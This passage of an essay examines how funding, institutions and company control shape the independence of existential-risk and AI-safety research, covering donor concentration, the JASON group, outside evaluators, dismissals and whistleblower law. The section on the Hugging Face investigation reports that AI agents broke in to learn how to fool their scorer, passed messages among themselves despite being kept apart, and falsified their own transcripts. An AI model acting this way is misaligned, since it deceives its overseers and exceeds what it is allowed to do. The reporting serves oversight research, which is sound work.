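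Short contracts are worse suited to dissent. Peurifoy needed some 15 years to get old nuclear weapons withdrawn, and a researcher with a 30% chance of a second contract would probably have left long before then. Researchers whose contracts are not renewed may also wonder whether the reason was their work or their opinions. The institute did, however, employ at least one open critic of its ideas.

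### One outlook and a few donors

The critic was Carla Zoe Cremer, who wrote a paper with Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that one outlook dominates the field, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It has three parts:

- transhumanism, here the view that it would be valuable for people to become something more than human;
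- total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, including that of people who do not yet exist;
- strong longtermism, the view that in some situations the best choice is the one with the best expected effect on the very distant future.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk follows from this outlook. Under that definition, it would be an existential catastrophe, as extinction would, if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. They report that fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also report that 90% of respondents in a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association were men. They concede that an unusual view may still be correct, but they worry that researchers who share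 it will overlook the same risks and may recommend dangerous remedies to protect a future that few others want.

The paper also lists donors. Elon Musk, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and the software millionaire Jaan Tallinn had all funded institutes in the field or helped to start them. Open Philanthropy had given $332 million by December 2021: $37 million for work on global catastrophic risks in general, $99 million for biosecurity and $196 million for risks from AI, though some of the AI grants had little to do with existential risk. The paper shows that the donors were few and that some shared the outlook, but not that the donors caused it to dominate, because Bostrom had published the main ideas before most of this money arrived.

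In a post that accompanied the paper, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described how colleagues had reacted to the drafts. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Much of the field's money comes from it. More than 20 people reviewed the paper, which went through 28 versions. Some reviewers improved it, but others, often senior scholars, tried to prevent its publication, mostly because they feared it would offend donors. Cremer wrote that she and her co-author did not know whether this fear was justified. Several people told the pair privately that they agreed with the criticisms but did not want their names attached.

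The replies were friendlier than Cremer might have expected. A commenter who makes funding decisions said criticism of this kind would not count against her, Kemp or their institutions. Another wrote that whoever had warned them "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". EA Funds, a grant-maker in the movement, said it wanted to fund critiques. Some readers thought the paper tried to cover too much and asserted points it should have argued, and one asked what the reported attempts to prevent publication had involved. Cremer and Kemp protected the reviewers' identities, so outsiders cannot check that part of their account.

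Both accounts could be true. If researchers believe that a donor punishes criticism, they will withhold it even if the donor would have welcomed it. Many American academics seem to overestimate their risk of dismissal in a similar way. A donor's public promise to accept criticism helps only if researchers trust it, and testing that promise is risky for a junior researcher.

Having more donors can reduce this fear. Suppose each donor has a 5% chance of taking offence at a paper and withdrawing. An institute with one donor then has a 5% chance of losing all its income. With ten equal donors who decide independently, it has a 40% chance of losing at least a tenth of its income, but less than a one in 10,000 chance of losing half or more. The average loss is 5% in both cases, but only the institute with one donor has to fear closure over a single paper. If the ten donors share the same advisers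 and all take offence together, the chance of losing all its income is again 5%.

In May 2023 FHI and CSER held a workshop on the problem. Eighteen researchers, including Sandberg, signed the resulting *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*. They argued that evidence about existential risk is too sparse to justify a single approach, and that power to support research should be "distributed among the community rather than allocated by a few actors and funders". They accepted that this would bring more conflict and make it harder for the field to agree on priorities.

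One critic asked the signatories to name the approaches they thought neglected. Another suspected that they used "diversity" to mean more left-wing environmentalism and had no plans to invite supporters of Donald Trump. A more sympathetic commenter warned that in a pluralist community the loudest unorthodox group can crowd out the quieter ones. The request for specifics is the hardest to answer because the signatories did not say who would distribute the money or how.

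Funding has changed since then, but it has not obviously become much less concentrated. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried became a second large donor in 2022, but his funding ended within the year when his business turned out to be a fraud. The MacArthur Foundation, long the largest private funder of work on nuclear dangers, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field and made its last grants there in 2023. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and remains a leading funder of work on catastrophic risk. Governments, including Britain's, now fund more AI research than they did in 2021, and AI companies employ many safety researchers. Research on nuclear winter or the collapse of civilisation has benefited much less from government or company spending.

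### How a funder can bias a field without corrupting anyone

Even if Open Philanthropy fully keeps its promise not to punish critics, its funding could still bias the field in a subtler way. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, use a formal model and the history of medicine to argue that an industry can bias a field while every scientist in it remains honest. This requires only that scientists use different methods and that those who do well get more resources.

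Suppose that a product really is hazardous and that 100 laboratories test it. Fifty use a method that detects the hazard 80% of the time, and 50 use one that detects it 40% of the time. The first group produces 10 reports of no hazard and the second produces 30. If the manufacturer renews only the laboratories that reported no hazard, 30 of the 40 survivors use the weaker method, so its share has risen from 50% to 75%. Nobody has altered a result or even felt any pressure. In general, each round multiplies the ratio of weak to strong laboratories by

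(1 − detection rate of the weak method) ÷ (1 − detection rate of the strong method)

which here is 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. If new laboratories copy the methods of the survivors until there are 100 again, the field changes quickly:

| Rounds of renewal | Laboratories using the weaker method | Laboratories that would report no hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% |
| One | 75% | 50% |
| Two | 90% | 56% |
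| Three | 96% | 59% |

After three rounds, most laboratories would call a hazardous product safe, and a survey of the literature would agree with them.

Something like this seems to have happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Drug companies supported researchers who judged the drugs by whether they suppressed the irregular beats, and the drugs did. In a large American trial in the late 1980s that measured deaths instead, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

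Holman and Bruner warn that adding money from an independent source can make the bias worse. A public agency might, for example, reward the laboratories with the most publications. The 40 that the manufacturer renewed have had more money and so have published more. If they win all the public grants as well, three-quarters of that money also goes to the weaker method, and the agency's reputation makes that method more credible. The agency would do better to choose at random from the original 100. It would do better still to test the laboratories on a hazard it had already confirmed, and fund those that found it. Of these, 40 would use the better method and 20 the worse.

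A funder can also choose which finished results to publicize. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) models a propagandist who shares only the genuine studies that suit the industry, and finds that this works best when the question is hard, each study is small and many scientists are working on the question. If each of 20 small studies has a 30% chance of missing a real hazard, the propagandist can expect to have six genuine studies to share. If the same data were pooled in one large study, there might be none.

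A third method is to fund good research on something else. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how companies can support even important work on how users contribute to a harm, which draws attention away from product design. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) describes strong evidence from many fields that industry money is associated with industry-friendly results, but this evidence cannot always show which of these methods is responsible.

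The same arithmetic applies to donors who fear a catastrophe. Suppose a technology is harmless, and 50 careful groups would each have a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, while 50 careless ones would each have a 30% chance. A donor who renews funding only for groups that raise an alarm can expect to keep five careful groups and 15 careless ones, so the careless share again rises to 75%. Cremer and Kemp's complaint could therefore hold even if nobody had punished a critic, as long as donors kept renewing funding for the people whose conclusions they found most important. Nobody has measured how much this has happened in research on existential risk, and measuring it would be hard because the field has few findings that anyone can check against events.

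### Public money and political pressure

A government that awards grants through panels of scientists is less likely than a single donor to impose one theory, but it can withdraw money from many fields at once. In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts to Columbia University, which it accused of tolerating harassment of Jewish students. Columbia agreed in July to pay more than $220 million to settle the dispute, and the government restored most of the grants. In April 2025 the administration froze more than $2 billion for Harvard within hours of the university's refusal to accept a list of demands, including an outside audit of the range of opinions among its staff and students. A large tuberculosis study was among the first projects ordered to stop. In September a federal judge ruled that the freeze was unlawful, and the government appealed.

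Elected officials have a right to set conditions on public money, and the administration's defenders say that taxpayers need not support universities that break civil rights law. But the tuberculosis researchers had no part in the dispute. If a university can lose its science grants over its admissions or its protests, researchers depend on decisions they cannot influence, and their managers have a reason to avoid any subject that might annoy a minister. Other parts of the state can limit the damage, as the court did, and as Congress did in January 2026 when it rejected a proposal to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half.

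The 2025 edition of the Academic Freedom Index, which combines the ratings of experts in each country, found that academic freedom had fallen significantly in 34 countries over a decade and risen in eight. The data stop at 2024, before these American disputes, but they show that public funding is not a safe source of support in many other countries either. A scientist whose own government dislikes the subject may be able to get funding only from a donor or another government.

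### JASON

Since 1960 the American government has also used a mixed arrangement called JASON. Its members are a few dozen academics, at first mostly physicists, who hold security clearances and spend part of each summer on questions from the Pentagon and other agencies. They keep their university posts, so they still have a salary if their advice is unwelcome. The group also chooses its own new members.

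In 1966 four JASON members who had heard talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam decided to study the idea. They concluded in a secret report that the weapons would bring little military advantage and might expose American forces to nuclear attack. Nobody knows whether the report changed any minds, since few officials seem to have favoured the idea. A 1995 report had a clearer effect. JASON found that the United States could maintain its existing nuclear weapons without further test explosions, and within days President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on all tests, however small.

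This kind of independence is limited, because sponsors still pose most of the questions and the public often cannot read the answers. Some of JASON's members also chose to help with the Vietnam War, designing a barrier of electronic sensors. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency stopped funding JASON after the group refused to admit people the agency had picked, and another Pentagon office took over. When the Pentagon ended its contract in 2019, the agency responsible for nuclear weapons became JASON's sponsor. JASON survived both times because it had more than one possible sponsor, and its members would have kept their jobs even if the group had closed.

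### Choosing a home

| Home | Who can end the work | Protection for a critic | Access to secret data | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University institute, such as FHI | The host faculty, or a donor who leaves | Strong in permanent posts, weak on short contracts | Little | Towards what journals and one discipline reward |
| Charity that lives on donations | The main donors | Depends on the contract and on how many donors there are | Little | Towards the donors' outlook |
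| Government laboratory or agency | Ministers and senior officials | Formal procedures, often slow | Good | Against findings that embarrass the agency |
| Academics with clearance, such as JASON | A sponsor, unless another steps in | Strong, because their salaries come from elsewhere | Good | Towards the sponsors' questions and the members' shared background |

No single kind of institution suits all research on existential risk. Universities and charities are good places to identify dangers that officials find absurd, as FHI did with several. Checking the safety of a secret weapon requires people like the members of JASON. The field is safer when it is spread across several kinds of institution, because a donor's collapse, friction with a faculty and a president's anger are unlikely to affect all of them in the same year.

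Whoever funds the research, it helps if researchers' salaries don't depend on someone who might dislike their results. JASON's members have this independence because they hold university jobs. A donor could provide it through an endowment, which an institute invests and spends slowly. At 4% a year, the £13.3 million that FHI received in 2018 would have brought in about £530,000 a year, enough to employ five researchers for as long as the fund lasted. At its peak, FHI had around 40 staff. Few donors choose to endow an institute. Those who expect a catastrophe within ten years want the 40 people now, and an endowed institute can continue long after it has run out of ideas. Sandberg was sorry to see FHI, his own institute, close, but he was consoled that it had not outlived its purpose.

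## Can research on AI risk be independent when companies hold the systems?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems decide who may study them. An endowment can pay researchers for decades, but it can't give them access to those systems. Outside researchers can criticise the companies freely, but they need permission to examine the models and records or speak to staff. Researchers who work for the companies see far more, but their employer can dismiss them.

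Anyone with an account can question a finished product and record its answers. This can show that a system behaves badly, but good answers are harder to interpret because some models behave differently when they detect a test. To investigate further, a researcher may need earlier versions of the model, logs of what it did inside the company, and conversations with the engineers who trained it. The most useful record is often the chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works toward its final answer.

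Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Researchers can then run the model themselves, and nobody can take back their copies. But they still lack the developer's logs and access to its engineers. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading companies, do not release the weights of their strongest models.

Outside checks also seem to be rare in published work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. None of them cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. When none of *n* papers passes such a test, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is

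3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

which for ten papers is about 28%. Navaie judged all ten papers himself and calls the result a pilot. The measure is also harsh on new work, since a paper can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to do.

Even a willing company cannot guarantee access, because a government can also cut researchers off. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew models under export controls. An agreement between a company and an outside researcher does not protect against this, and nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that is no longer available.

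### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI then opened some of its records to three outsiders: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit.

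Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice to address gaps in the data. They could question staff, and they received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, with the raw chain of thought. They accepted no payment, though OpenAI supplied the computing power.

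They found from these records that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had managed to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

They could also help explain why the agents broke in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had first reported that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. The transcripts suggested that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Securing the answers would therefore do little to prevent a repeat, while removing impossible tasks might help. An investigator who saw only the damage at Hugging Face could hardly have discovered this.

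The investigators also found that some agents had tested ways to falsify their own transcripts, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of those examined. The agents' reasoning showed that they were nearly always trying to deceive the scorer, and rarely a person.

OpenAI's terms excluded a great deal from the investigation. In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) notes that nearly all the data came from 7–13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. The investigators could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned remedies. Nor could they run the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers could not use it either. They could therefore read what the model had done but could not test whether it would do the same under different conditions.

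There was also far too much text for three people to read. They gave most of the work to AI agents, mainly running a model that had played a small part in the attack. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Suppose that one transcript in a thousand contained some alarming behaviour, and that the 1,300 transcripts were a random sample. A reader who never missed an example would have had about a 73% chance of finding at least one. A reader who missed half of the examples would have had a 48% chance. Neither figure applies to the weeks that OpenAI excluded, because the sample contained no transcripts from them.

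OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although it had agreed in advance that the investigators could describe their terms. Wijk and his colleagues stated that, apart from redactions they had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* still refused to call the work independent, because OpenAI could decline to invite METR and Redwood next time. That possibility does put pressure on investigators who hope to return. But the findings embarrassed OpenAI, so it evidently did not remove everything awkward. The narrow scope did more harm than the redactions, because readers can allow for gaps that the investigators point out, but they cannot know what the investigators would have found if they had been allowed to ask other questions.

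### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood, and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry.

All three dispute the reasons they were given:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, with no details and nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.
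- Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. The three researchers' open letter, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, explains that he removed sensitive details from material before he shared it.
- Wang said that the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* she explains that she had once needed this access for work and could not get the technical staff to remove it. The letter adds that she clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told an executive.

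OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes the full statement. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside group.

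Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed them, that they worked on safety, or that Korbak had dealt with the outside investigators. The dispute is over whether they broke the rules and, if so, whether that was the real reason OpenAI dismissed them. METR declined to comment.

Some of the public evidence favours OpenAI, which had tolerated criticism from Korbak and Balesni, at least for a time. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz recalls Korbak posting that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. But Mowshowitz also points to earlier departures as evidence against the company. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner has said that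 he was punished for taking security worries to the board.

OpenAI's silence about the details is only weak evidence of a pretext. Suppose that a company with good reasons would publish the details 20% of the time, and a company with a pretext would publish something convincing 5% of the time. If the two were equally likely at the outset, silence would raise the probability of a pretext from 50% to only about 54%.

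The dismissals affect colleagues regardless of who is right. An employee who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal can't tell which conversations are safe, and people already have reasons to let somebody else speak first. The letter therefore asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, it also asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI said that it strongly agreed with the recommendations, but saying so did not commit it to carrying them out.

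### The promised evaluators

On 12 September, Anthropic promised to let third-party evaluators work inside the company. These are organizations that test a company's systems or safety practices and that the company does not own. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same promise that day, offering evaluators "employee-like access".

Both companies first tried to keep considerable control over what the evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic then became more flexible and announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees now have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can redact narrow categories of information, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction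 is unjustified.

METR's staff still cannot see customer data, legally protected communications or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights so far. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological dangers, needs the company's approval to publish.

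OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Review | Access | Publication | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Mostly one week of events |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people, close to that of a risk assessment team | No veto, narrow redactions that METR can dispute | No customer data or model architecture |
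| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people for four months | OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI chooses which staff they may freely talk to |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks, a handful of models and selected tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI | OpenAI approves the team and any extra access |

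METR's new work at OpenAI concerns the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to auditing.

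The rules about staff are the most restrictive. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This makes it almost impossible for such an employee to confide in Apollo. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can prove it some other way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it may report a refusal to confirm. The rule keeps gossip out of print, but it could also keep out true claims that are hard to prove. If an engineer says that a safety test never took place, there may be no record to prove it, and the evaluators would depend on OpenAI to admit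 it.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI answered that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators were well chosen and credits OpenAI for acting voluntarily, but concludes that it has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports that conclusion, stating that the access is not comparable to an employee's.

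Transluce won some useful safeguards. It will publicly list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the report unredacted. Its six weeks were due to start in early December 2026, so it had not yet reached any conclusions.

Evaluators can also come to depend on a company for money, as research institutes depend on their donors. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially. But in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects that it and the consulting firm Accenture will each invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but a business partner is a less convincing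 critic than an organisation with nothing to sell. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding the work. A levy on all AI companies, paid to a body that assigned the evaluators, would stop each company from choosing its own.

### What company researchers may publish

People who leave a company can usually speak more freely than those who stay, but OpenAI restricted its former employees too. It asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, said he gave up his shares to keep the right to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. After the news site Vox published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares. It also dropped the clause from its exit papers and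 released most former employees from it.

Companies can also restrict the scientific papers their researchers publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI and required more internal approvals. Former staff said the changes were meant to protect its lead over competitors. The company continued to publish a great deal. Six months is not long in most sciences, but AI companies may train and release a new model in that time, so a warning about the old one can arrive too late to be useful.

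Companies give three main reasons for withholding information:

- **Misuse.** Some findings would help people who want to do harm, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards.
- **Security.** Details of a company's defences would help someone steal its models or break into its systems.
- **Competition.** Training methods and computing resources are trade secrets that a rival could copy.

Concerns about misuse and security can justify keeping a method secret for a while. Competition is a weaker reason from the public's point of view, though a company that published alone would be at a disadvantage to its rivals. But the same facts can matter for all three. Reuters' sources said that disputes arose because information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, if a company changes its training so that people can no longer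 follow a model's chain of thought, outsiders need to know, even though the change may be the secret behind the model's success.

### What the law protects

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, a legislator or the public. Whistleblowers need to know in advance whom the law will protect. Three measures apply specifically to AI or have been extended to it.

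| Measure | People protected | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
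| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a pending federal bill | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, security lapses, or a poor response to a specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a superior |
| European Union whistleblower directive, extended to the AI Act from August 2026 | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities, and in some cases the public |

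Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far below a global catastrophe, but an employee must still have reasonable cause to think that the danger meets it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

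Korbak's dispute shows that legal protection for a warning depends on who receives it. SB 53 might protect an employee for warning a superior about a danger, but it would not protect the same employee for telling METR, which is neither an attorney general nor a manager. An employee who sued would have to show that the warning contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. That would force the company to disclose its reasons for the dismissal, which it can now keep private, but only if a court accepted that the warning concerned a catastrophic risk. A general worry about losing the ability to monitor AI agents might not qualify.

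The federal bill would cover more people and more kinds of danger, and would stop employers from using private contracts to waive these rights. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, but it has no legal force unless Congress passes it. Even then, it would not list outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell.

The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. The EU's Whistleblower Directive also protects people who go to the press if the authorities take no appropriate action within the set time, normally three months, or if the public faces imminent danger. The directive covers breaches of law, so it offers little to someone who thinks a lawful practice could end in disaster. An engineer in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but may find it hard to enforce European protection against an American employer.

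### Audits and outside testers

A law can also give outsiders access without relying on a whistleblower. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. But the companies write these documents themselves. Legislators removed a requirement for annual independent audits from 2030 before they passed the bill. In the White House Accord of September 2026, leading AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary.

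The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model, including its source code, and to appoint independent experts to examine it. It is less clear how far these powers extend to models that companies use only internally, and such a model caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Courts can force companies to hand over records too. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In such a case the state can demand internal documents and question staff under oath, including staff the company has not approved for interviews. But lawsuits take years, begin after the harm, and often end in settlements that keep the evidence private.

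METR has asked companies to log every case of serious misbehaviour by their agents and have the worst ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. This would be closer to how air accidents are investigated. An outside body with a legal right to investigate could have chosen its own questions about the Hugging Face breach and included the months before July.

Companies can close the accounts of people who test AI products without an invitation, or sue them, because terms of use often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which safety testers must try to do. In March 2024 hundreds of researchers signed a letter asking companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish testing done in good faith. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but this does not stop private lawsuits and may not cover research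 such as a study of whether a model deceives its users. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption that would have let researchers bypass technical barriers to study bias and other harmful outputs.

A safe harbour would place little burden on companies and would let critics test systems without a company's approval. But it would protect only people who test what the public can already use, so it would not have given anyone the 1,300 transcripts.

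### Deciding which findings to withhold

However much access outsiders get, someone still has to decide which findings stay secret. Navaie proposes a code of practice for AI safety research with four levels of disclosure, which gives laboratories options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and a procedure for judging claims that a result is too dangerous to release. People could apply the code's scoring system fairly consistently to eight existing papers, which shows that the system is workable but not that research done under the code is more reliable. Navaie stresses that the code does not certify any AI system as safe.

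Outside review of decisions to withhold research is most valuable for findings about alignment, because withholding them can be dangerous in itself. Suppose a company discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide what they are doing. Every other company that uses the method needs to know, and an attacker gains little from the disclosure. If the company instead finds a technique for making a model evade its monitors, others need to know that the technique exists, but few need the instructions. A company that makes these decisions alone can describe an embarrassing finding as a hazardous one. An outside reviewer who could read the withheld work would make this harder, especially if the company had to say whether its reason was misuse, security or competition and had to renew the decision after a fixed time.

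Companies' risk models describe how an AI system might cause harm and how likely each step is. Tiered disclosure would suit these models, because a full account of a biological attack, for example, would help attackers. The public could see the type of harm, the estimated probability and the main assumptions, while vetted specialists checked the individual steps, much as managed access works for sensitive data in biology. Some of these specialists should be people the company did not choose, because the estimate may depend on an assumption that only the specialists can see.

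For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a general report after the companies approved what it could disclose. This approval is the weak point, because nobody else could overrule a company's refusal.

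Review before publication would apply to dangerous papers from anywhere. Gregory Breit's committee reviewed fission research this way in 1940, when journals controlled what physicists could print. AI researchers routinely post papers online, so a committee attached to journals would miss many of them. Reviewers inside companies would see the most advanced work but answer to people with a commercial interest in the result.

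Even good reviewers would stop many harmless papers, because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 papers a year are dangerous, and that reviewers catch 80% of these but also wrongly stop 2% of the others. They would stop four dangerous papers and about 20 harmless ones, so about five in six authors whose papers were stopped would have a justified complaint. These authors would need a quick appeal to someone outside the original committee. Reviewers could also make fewer such mistakes by asking authors to remove a particular method before considering whether to stop the whole paper.
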